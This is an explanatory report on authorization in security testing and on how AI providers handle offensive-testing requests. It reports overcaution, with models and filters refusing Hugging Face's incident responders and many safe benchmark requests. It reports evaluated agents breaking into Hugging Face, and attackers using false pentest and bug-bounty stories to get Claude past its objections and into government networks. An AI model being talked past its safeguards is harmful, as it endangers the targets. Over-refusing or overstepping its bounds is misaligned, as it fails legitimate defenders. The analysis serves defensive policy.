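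The AI version covers people who probe a model's behavior, try to bypass its safety measures or look for unintended outputs. Some of that work doesn't involve breaking into a computer, so the older definition fits it badly. Companies can adopt either text or both. A company that turns on the AI version can turn it off only through its HackerOne account manager.

This safe harbor protects research on a company's AI system. It doesn't give anyone permission to use an AI model against the company's website or network, though its name could suggest otherwise to a tester who uses AI. That permission depends on the program's ordinary rules, including any restrictions on automated tools.

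### Permission after the fact: the Uber case

Companies sometimes relabel a break-in as research after it happens. The clearest American ruling on this is the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), which concerns Uber's former chief security officer.

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's AWS storage in public code on GitHub and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating Uber's security. Uber hired Sullivan in 2015, and he testified to the agency about how the company encrypted data.

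In October 2016, hackers used stolen credentials to get into Uber's private GitHub account. They found AWS keys there and downloaded the names and license numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). Sullivan and his colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the intrusion as research and didn't mention that they had downloaded any data. They first signed with pseudonyms, and Uber had them sign again once it knew their real names.

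Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the hack. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about it but falsely said that no data had been taken. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019 to a CFAA offense, among other crimes. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means knowing of a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years of probation in 2023.

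Misprision is the charge that matters for testers, because Sullivan could only have concealed a felony if the hackers had committed one. His lawyers therefore argued that Uber had authorized the access afterward by signing the agreement. At the hearing, Courthouse News reported, they said Uber could change the terms of its bounty program whenever it liked. Judge Margaret McKeown called the argument "troubling" and pointed out that the hackers hadn't qualified for the program at the time, because they had used a prohibited AWS key.

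The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion in November. McKeown based her reasoning on authorization mostly on the verb tense in the CFAA, which punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Because the verb is in the present tense, a court has to look at whether the person had permission at the moment of access. These hackers had none, and no later agreement could supply it. The judges also rejected Sullivan's claim that he had honestly believed otherwise. He was a former computer crime prosecutor, he had regarded the access as unauthorized before the agreement, and he still called the hackers "unauthorized" a year later.

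McKeown also argued that, in practice, if companies could change permission retroactively, hackers could steal data and then demand a change to the bounty rules as part of the ransom. Companies could also criminalize research they had permitted by changing the terms later, which would give researchers good reason to avoid bounty programs.

This partly answers the question that Voatz raised by removing its legal protections for researchers. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, a company can't make past access criminal by changing its policy if the researcher had valid permission at the time. Researchers would still have to prove what the policy contained that day, and they could still face other claims, such as breach of contract.

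For the same reason, a bounty payment is poor evidence that a test was authorized. Companies may pay for a report because they are grateful or, like Uber, because they want to keep the break-in quiet. Even an agreement written by the company's chief security officer doesn't authorize a break-in that happened before it was signed.

Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review only the jury instructions on obstruction. The Court declined on June 29, 2026, without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2026). The ruling on authorization therefore stands in the Ninth Circuit, but the Supreme Court hasn't endorsed it nationwide.

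### Protection written into law

Some countries protect researchers by statute, so they don't have to rely on a prosecutor's policy or an owner's promise. Belgium did this in 2023, and the rules are now in its 2024 cybersecurity law. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Britain's Computer Misuse Act had no defense for research done without consent when Parliament passed it in 1990.

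| Country | When the law protects a tester | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Even without the owner's consent, if the tester reports the flaw | No intent to defraud or harm; a first report to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and a full one within 72; no more than necessary; no publication without the authority's agreement |
| Portugal | Even without the owner's consent, if the sole aim is to improve security | An immediate report to the owner and the national authority; no profit beyond normal professional pay; no denial of service, phishing or password theft; deletion of data within 10 days of a fix |
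| UK, under the 1990 act | With consent from someone entitled to control access | The act treats access without such consent as unauthorized; the offense requires the person to know this |

The Belgian and Portuguese conditions mostly concern what the tester does during and after the test. An outsider asked to help beforehand can't know whether the tester will report within 24 hours or delete the data. The British rule can in principle be checked in advance, but that requires knowing who was entitled to consent, which was also the problem at the Iowa courthouse.

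Portugal's limit on profit could also cause trouble for bounty hunters. A reward a company has already offered looks like normal pay for professional work, but a researcher who finds a flaw first and then asks for money is in a weaker position. The students in the FreeHour case, in Malta, had asked about a bounty before the police searches. Asking isn't extortion, but a suspicious company or police officer could mistake it for that.

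### How companies answered requests for permission

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the owner first. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested how well that worked. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, were recruited to write to 75 consumer technology companies. Each request named one product, such as a printer, drone or smart home device, and asked for permission to examine it and possibly get around its security. About half the requests mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts breaking digital locks.

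The researchers emailed senior staff, mostly in technical jobs. If a company didn't reply, three of the four researchers sent a registered letter to its legal department. The most common result was no reply.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| No reply | 39 |
| Permission granted | 15 |
| Discussion that never reached an answer | 10 |
| Discussion ended by the researchers, usually because the company wanted a phone call | 6 |
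| Permission refused | 5 |

Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions. Most wanted advance warning of the findings, and four wanted control over what the researchers published.

Academics did much better than independents. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that companies granted 13 of 33 requests from academics and 2 of 20 from independents, excluding companies that might never have received a request and discussions that the researchers ended themselves. The gap was statistically significant, but academic status may not explain all of it. Of the 33 companies that academics asked, 15 already had a public disclosure policy, compared with 3 of the 20 that independents asked, and companies with policies seemed somewhat more willing to agree.

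The team also surveyed 110 vulnerability researchers. Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat over their work, and two had been defendants in court. About half had feared legal action, and roughly half of those had dropped or changed a project because of it. One wrote of having "sat on a vuln for a decade". Most of the 1,369 people invited did not respond, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer.

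These figures are dated, because the team collected them before the 2022 charging policy and before standard safe harbors became common. The team also asked about products that a researcher can buy and take apart at home, which raise different legal questions from a company's live servers. But the figures show a drawback of requiring individual written permission for every test. In 2017 a well-known independent researcher had very little chance of getting it, even though a well-known professor had a fair chance.

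### Is an AI provider liable for helping?

No court is known to have decided whether an AI provider is liable when its model helps someone carry out an unauthorized test. Existing law gives some guidance on the user's liability but much less on the provider's.

The CFAA is mainly about access, and a company whose model explains a login flaw hasn't accessed the target. But federal law also punishes people who aid a crime, and anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they or someone else did it directly. The Ninth Circuit relied on the second rule when it upheld Sullivan's obstruction conviction, because he had caused Uber to withhold information it had a duty to give the FTC. The same rule would probably cover a user who sends an AI agent into a system they know they may not enter, even though the agent typed the commands.

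The provider is in a different position because aiding a crime generally requires intending to help it and knowing what makes it criminal. A provider has a good defense if its model helped because the user told a plausible story about a signed contract. The defense is weaker if the user told the model that the owner had refused permission and the model helped anyway. A human employee's knowledge can often count as the employer's, but no court has settled whether information given to a model can count as the provider's knowledge. It is also unsettled whether a provider itself "accesses" a target when an agent running on its servers sends the attack.

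Victims can also sue violators under the CFAA, but not for negligently designed software. An AI provider would surely rely on that exclusion. The owner of the damaged system might answer that the model's conduct was a service the provider was running at the time, not a defect in a finished product. The exclusion doesn't bar claims under state negligence law. The provider's terms may make the user responsible for having permission, but the system's owner never agreed to those terms.

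Safe harbors don't clearly protect companies that supply a researcher's tools. HackerOne's text addresses the researcher and doesn't mention tool providers. If the research was authorized, the provider normally hasn't aided any unauthorized access, so its best protection is usually the tester's permission.

Much depends on what a provider knows, but not asking about authorization may not protect it. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, so a prosecutor could use that argument against a company that designed its checks never to find out. Asking carries a risk too, because a provider that receives an obviously false authorization letter has learned something a prosecutor could use. No court has decided how much a provider must ask before its ignorance counts as honest.

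## Can a model judge authorization from what the user says?

The simplest way for an AI provider to check authorization is to have the model ask the user. But a penetration tester and a thief will both reply that the client has signed a contract. The police could phone the people named in the Iowa testers' letter, whereas a user can type this claim in a few seconds and the model usually has no one to phone to check it.

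### What a free claim is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 10,000 requests for help with offensive testing, and that 100 of them are malicious. Honest testers mention their permission 90% of the time. Attackers know what honest testers say, so they claim permission 90% of the time too. Then 9,000 requests include a claim of permission, and 90 of those are malicious, which is 1%, the same share as among all the requests.

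The calculation is a case of Bayes' theorem:

> odds that a user is malicious, given the evidence = odds beforehand × (share of malicious users who show the evidence ÷ share of honest users who show it)

For the claim of permission, the fraction in brackets is 90% divided by 90%, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. The claim would be reassuring only if attackers made it less often than honest users, and attackers have no reason to hold back. It could even count slightly against the user. If only 60% of honest testers mentioned their permission, 90 of the 6,030 people claiming it would be malicious, or about 1.5%. This is plausible because people doing routine work often don't explain themselves, while someone who expects a refusal has a reason to.

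Now suppose the provider ignores the claims and applies a check to all 10,000 requests, and that 95% of honest users and 5% of malicious users pass it.

| Group | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Users who claim permission | 8,910 | 90 | 1% |
| Users who pass the check | 9,405 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Users who fail the check | 495 | 95 | 16% |

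The check is much more reliable when users pass than when they fail. Only 5 of the 9,410 who pass are malicious, but the provider refuses 495 honest users to stop 95 attackers, or about five for each attacker. That would be a bad tradeoff if the users wanted an explanation of a well-known type of flaw, which they could look up anyway, but a good one if they wanted a working attack on a hospital.

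The example also assumes that everyone tries only once. If attackers could open new accounts and had an independent 5% chance of success each time, more than half would succeed within 14 attempts.

### False claims in two campaigns

Attackers have claimed to have permission in real operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude for most of the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

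The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to start. According to Anthropic, each technical task looked legitimate in isolation, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Even if the operators' story had been true, it would not have shown that any target had agreed to a test. The pattern of targets was better evidence, because few firms could have had permission from so many unrelated companies and governments at once. But someone who saw only one conversation about one target might not have noticed it.

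The second campaign targeted Mexican government agencies. In February 2026, the insurance trade publication Claims Journal reported on research by Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that had found the attacker's conversations with Claude. Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) puts the number of agencies at nine and dates the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, although Claims Journal reported that it lasted about a month.

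The attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty. When the instructions included hiding evidence of the work, Claude objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." Researchers need to document what they do so that they can report it. The attacker later got Claude to comply, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic said that Claude still refused some requests after that, and that the company had banned the accounts.

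Parts of Gambit's account are disputed. Gambit said the attacker also got useful help from ChatGPT, but OpenAI said its tools had refused. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had broken into its systems. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic's account supports the main point that the user got past Claude's objections.

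Claude couldn't tell from the conversation whether the user was in a bounty program, but it could see that the instructions didn't fit the story, which was a good reason to stop. Its doubt didn't last, though. A human consultant who had caught a client in such a contradiction would probably have refused the next request as well.

A real bounty record wouldn't have proved authorization either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who broke into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected genuine HackerOne payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, the extortionist could have shown a provider real evidence of legitimate work for the same companies.

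### How current models treat the request and the story

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built from known flaws in real software and from hacking contests. The researchers ran each task's three phases separately, for a total of 1,290 requests per model, all in isolated test environments. In the first phase, the model has to find and explain a flaw. In the second, it has to write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. In the third, it has to write an exploit that uses the flaw for something harmful, such as running code on the server.

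Proofs of concept are the hardest to judge because some only crash a program while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each one on a four-level scale, the Task Weaponization Score, by how much work an attacker would still have to do.

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and can be reached | Safe |
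| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | Safe |
| 3 | A strong, reusable capability that still needs some work | Risky |
| 4 | The unauthorized result itself, or nearly | Risky |

Saebo and colleagues count all explanations as safe and all exploits as risky, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. To test the scale, they gave models working proofs of concept and asked for exploits. A DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with a level 4 proof, compared with 15 without it. A level 3 proof raised its successes only from 14 to 17 out of 24. In about one pair of ratings in six, the experts disagreed on whether a proof was safe or risky.

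Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning they are available only through the provider. Five of those seven, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, so they refused all the risky requests but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused only 15 of their 3,870 requests in total.

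None of the ten models did better overall than a crude rule of allowing explanations and refusing everything else, which would accept 73% of the safe requests and refuse all the risky ones. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score. The two closed models that wrote some proofs of concept were bad at telling the levels apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe proofs of concept and 13% of the risky ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe ones (93%) than the risky ones (76%).

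Closed models refused 5,614 times, but only 28 of those refusals were in the model's own words. The other 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's content filters or from the provider switching the request to another model. The provider's software usually intervened first, so any ability the models have to weigh a user's explanation hardly affected the outcome. Some refusals came late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (word fragments) before a refusal, and in 12 cases that model or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof or exploit.

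Saebo and colleagues also added a story to the request in 50 of the tasks. They told five models that the user was doing a university assignment, working on the software maker's security team, running a penetration test for a client, or measuring the model's abilities. The penetration test version included the claim that an agreed scope and written authorization covered the work.

The stories made little difference for three of the models, but they made Opus 5.5 more cautious with safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra more willing to help with risky ones.

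| Model | Result measured | No story | With a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe requests it helped with | 53.4% | 37.0% to 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky requests it refused | 54.5% | 20.8% to 50.6% |

The university assignment had the largest effect in both rows. Saebo and colleagues show the penetration test result only in a chart, so the printed numbers only place it somewhere within these wide ranges. The 50 tasks contain 73 safe and 77 risky requests, so the weakest story changed two answers for Opus 5.5 and three for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers ran each model only once, so changes that small could be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra's drop from 54.5% to 20.8% is much harder to attribute to chance, because it refused 26 fewer risky requests.

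The same story therefore made one model stricter and another laxer, though it gave neither any evidence of whether the user had permission. Saebo and colleagues describe the stories in the main text as realistic context that users might add, but in an appendix they call them "prefix jailbreaks" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). Both descriptions are fair, since an honest tester and an attacker could send the same words.

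*CyberDualEval* scores a refusal to write an exploit as correct every time, even if the user is a penetration tester whose contract calls for the exploit, so it doesn't measure whether models can recognize authorization. The researchers are asking how much harm a malicious user could do with the answer, which a provider can estimate without knowing who the user is.

Other researchers have found models easier to persuade. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models received an offensive task described as authorized penetration testing, and none of them kept refusing. All four were smaller or older than the closed models in *CyberDualEval*. The lack of sustained refusals also doesn't show that the description persuaded them, because they might have helped without it.

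### An earlier finding that claims backfire

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that saying one has permission makes a refusal more likely. It analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students all had permission for what they were doing. Three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, including 21.8% of those with a sign of authorization and 11.6% of those without one.

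Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A user's explanation may signal that the request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers. That lesson would be reasonable if attackers did claim permission more often than honest users, as in the 60% example.

But the study is weak evidence about claims of permission, because the researchers labeled the prompts with a program that searched for 11 words and phrases. Some, such as "authorized" and "blue team" (the defending side), fit well, but others, such as "our network", "competition" and "defender", are too broad. A student who wrote "our network is slow" would have counted as claiming authorization, and so, presumably, would one who asked about Microsoft Defender, the Windows antivirus program.

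The program that counted refusals was also rough. It searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious", so it would have counted a helpful explanation of why a file was potentially malicious as a refusal. This may partly explain the 34.3% refusal rate that the researchers report for malware analysis. Three of the researchers read 200 answers themselves and judged 35% to be refusals, compared with the program's 50%.

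Nobody assigned the claims at random, either. Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that looked bad, in which case the request could have caused the refusals, rather than the claim. Campbell and colleagues found the highest refusal rate, 50%, among prompts with both a sign of authorization and an attack-related word such as "exploit". Their published percentages imply that this group had only about ten prompts. The whole authorization group was about 6% of the total, or roughly 140 prompts.

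To address this, the researchers had a model rewrite prompts to remove the signs of authorization. Refusals then fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about a dozen answers. They describe this as a test on prompts that the models had already refused. Models' answers vary between tries, so some of those prompts would probably have succeeded on a second try without any changes, and the test couldn't detect new refusals among prompts that weren't refused the first time. The rewriting could also change more than intended. In the researchers' example, the original prompt was about training "cyber athletes" for a competition try-out, and the new one was about enhancing "our skills".

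A better test would send each prompt several times with a claim of permission and several times without one, changing nothing else. The experiment by Saebo and colleagues is closer to this, though they ran it only once on 50 tasks. The two studies suggest that a claim of permission can make a model more or less likely to help, but they don't give a provider a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

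### When Hugging Face needed help

A model can do harm by refusing legitimate users, including defenders in the middle of an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew where the attack came from, describes how its staff tried to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

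Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen passwords and keys, inside the company.

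Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company later identified them in a technical account as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work."

Permission was unusually simple in this case. Hugging Face owned the logs it wanted to read, so it needed nobody else's consent, whereas a contractor testing Harbour Shop's login page needs the shop's agreement. The providers' safeguards seem to have reacted to the attack code rather than to what the staff wanted done with it. The staff could have truthfully told the model "we are the victims", but an attacker reviewing a half-finished break-in could have told it the same thing.

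Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't rely on tools that might refuse to process malicious code or flag its account. He argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took the incident as proof that restrictions on American models were hurting defense.

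Delangue has a business interest in recommending open models. His company was more careful in its disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. That advice is sensible for a company with the necessary hardware and staff, but a small retailer with one IT manager would find it much harder to follow and would lose more if a commercial model refused to help.

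Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost to the refusals. Both it and the intruders had another option, so it's unclear what the refusals achieved. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Anyone who can run such a model can avoid a commercial provider's safeguards completely. Even so, the attackers in the espionage and Mexican campaigns chose commercial models and put effort into deceiving them, so they must have seen some advantage in using them. Safeguards on those models can still slow such attackers down and let the provider notice and ban them.

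### Should a model ignore the claim?

A model could disregard what users say about themselves and judge only what they ask for. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction and accepted the same request with another. They consider stated purpose an unreliable basis for a decision because malicious users can hide their purpose.

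One proposal is to rate each request on five properties that don't depend on the user's story: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to check a private program for common flaws rates as a minimal contribution to an attack. If the user also wants the model to write exploits for any flaws it finds, find targets, and run the exploits against them, the rating rises to nearly full automation.

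The approach treats people the same whether or not they know the right thing to say, and it lets a provider explain its decisions and check them for consistency. It also puts the strictest limits where mistakes would do the most harm. But it can't determine who has permission. If Harbour Shop's contractor and an attacker both ask a model to get past the shop's login page, the provider has to help both or refuse both. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks at each request alone, so it can miss an attack split into innocent-looking parts, as in the espionage campaign. They also suggest that providers could allow more to users whose identity they have verified, which would again use information about the user, but from a source other than the user's own word.

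A model that ignored everything users say would also ignore admissions. Linder and colleagues correctly note that an openly malicious introduction changes the stated purpose of a request but not its substance. Even so, a user who announces a plan to rob a company gives much better evidence than one who announces a contract, because honest testers have no reason to pretend to be criminals. Malicious users rarely make such admissions, but honest users almost never do, so the ratio between the two in the formula could be very large.

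Jones and colleagues want an agent to consider both what the user says and what it can find out about the target, for instance from the site's security certificate and pages. They would have models always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power grid and transportation systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide all other cases by context.

Their experiments suggest that models were not ready for this. The agents examined the target and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs against realistic copies of sensitive sites. The newest models tested are already out of date, so current ones may do better.

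A fixed list of forbidden targets would have ruled out the Mexican campaign, whatever the attacker said about a bounty. It would also rule out a lot of legitimate work, such as research under a US federal agency's disclosure policy or penetration testing for hospitals, which arguably need it more than most organizations. An agent can learn what a system is by looking at it, but usually not whether the owner has agreed to this test by this person.

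A claim of permission is more useful for setting limits on the work than for deciding whether to trust the user. Suppose a user says that Harbour Shop has hired them to test its main website this week, with the payment site excluded and no more than five requests a second. The model can't verify any of this, but it can hold the user to those limits by declining to touch the payment site and asking questions if the work continues into the following week. This helps an honest tester avoid an expensive mistake, while a liar gets no extra help for supplying the details and still has to keep to them. If the requests stop matching the user's account, as they did in the Mexican case, the model has a reason to refuse that it would have missed by ignoring the account.

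A user's claim of authorization is useful evidence only if it doesn't unlock anything on its own. Once attackers learn that mentioning a contract gets them an exploit, they will all mention one, and the claim will no longer help distinguish them from honest testers. A provider could therefore reasonably let the model restrict its help based on what the user says, and end the conversation if the user admits bad intent, but decide how much risky help to offer on other grounds. This puts honest testers at a disadvantage when they need an exploit for a live system and can offer only their word. To help them without also helping everyone who imitates them, a provider needs evidence that an attacker can't simply type, such as the results of vetting the user in advance.

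## What do AI providers verify before they assist with offensive testing?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programs for security professionals. Google and other developers may run programs with different terms. Vetting applicants in advance gives a provider stronger evidence than a typed claim of permission, because a passport or a company is harder to fake. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly check who the applicant is, and their published rules rely largely on the applicant's word that each test is permitted.

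Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual-use, and that defenders can apply for fuller access. Anthropic has some evidence that defenders benefit. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that organizations with early access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model family for cybersecurity, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. OpenAI makes a similar case in its terms for participants, but admits it doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse.

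### How the programs grew

Anthropic began in April 2026 with two schemes. One, Project Glasswing, gave roughly 50 organizations access to an early version of Mythos so that they could secure critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The other, the original Cyber Verification Program, relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. In an approval email on September 2, Anthropic told a customer that the safeguards would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). On October 6, Anthropic merged the two schemes into one program with three tiers.

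OpenAI already had a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic launched its verification program. By June 17, OpenAI had two levels of approval. One reduced refusals on its general model, GPT-5.5, for defensive work. The other gave access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing and could require further approval. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10.

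### Anthropic's three tiers

The table shows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, as they stood on December 2, 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized penetration tests and red team exercises, exploit development | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
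| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users | No default limit, but individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The applicant must show that it is authorized to test such systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without applying again.

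Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request made with stated malicious intent. These limits can be stricter than the system owner's own rules. For example, Harbour Shop might hire a firm to test whether one search request could freeze an identical copy of its server. Anthropic's ban on denial of service appears to apply even though the shop has agreed to the test and no customer would notice it.

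Every applicant has to prove who they are. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. Persona, an identity verification company, runs these checks for Anthropic, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Applicants then describe their security work.

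For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants further evidence, which depends on the kind of organization.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house team | Proof of a security program, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that each test is authorized; and certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |
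| Government team | The same, without the proof of a security program |
| Testing firm | One of: a recent credit for a publicly listed flaw, a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), or authority to issue the public identification numbers for flaws |
| Smaller firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

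Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as a public register or a certificate issuer's website. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

In-house and government teams must confirm that "each test is authorized in advance by someone with authority over the systems". This wording is better than a general promise to act legally, because it covers both whether permission exists and whether the right person gave it. But it is still an attestation. The officials who hired the Iowa courthouse testers would probably have made it in good faith, since they seem to have assumed they could permit the test.

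Anthropic doesn't list this confirmation among its requirements for testing firms, which is surprising because they mostly test other people's systems. They also need a second approval before they work for clients, and the contract they accept at that stage, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, may include a similar promise.

### Protecting an approved account

An attacker who can't pass the vetting might steal an account from someone who has. Anthropic's security requirements make this harder and are stricter at higher tiers. For Defense Access, an organization attests that its staff sign in with a second factor and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords its software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second factor must resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

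Organizations that want Red Team Access already attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in and company accounts and devices, control outbound network traffic, and run background checks on staff. For Specialized Access, they add single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

Anthropic's software enforces a few of these rules. In Claude Console, the site where organizations manage their use of the models, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organization exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic has no comparable way to see whether a firm ran a background check.

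Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may do internal work without retention. By default, people must also be able to review alerts from automated monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such reviews, so the program is open there only to organizations with an exemption. The retained data could show Anthropic which systems an approved user attacked, but only after the work had begun.

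### Work for clients

Approval for a tier normally covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to test a client's systems must first get approval for internal use, then apply again for external use. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.

Most testing firms would apply to offer a managed service, in which the firm's own staff use Claude and review the results. The client receives only finished work, such as a report, and never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. The application describes how the service runs and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic asks for a separate application for each service, but not for each client.

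The October 24 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* defined a managed service as work on code and systems that the customer owns or operates. Under that definition, a firm working for Harbour Shop could test the main website but not the payment page, and the firm itself would have to notice that another company runs that page.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is mainly for defensive work. As of November 30, 2026, OpenAI reduces refusals for approved Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. Its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organization has Daybreak Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval.

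Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18 and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. As of November 28, OpenAI verifies the key's model using signed information from the key, and it rejects two key models by name. People who already had access had to meet the account security requirements by October 1 to keep it.

OpenAI requires organizations to fill in a form and then verify their business through Persona, which Anthropic also uses. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as of November 16, describes a further stage in which OpenAI runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks", but doesn't list the checks. OpenAI may ask about an organization's security capabilities and plans, but it publishes no equivalent of Anthropic's table of accepted evidence. Organizations with Red must enforce single sign-on, and by default they can use GPT-6 Cyber through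 the API only from approved internet addresses.

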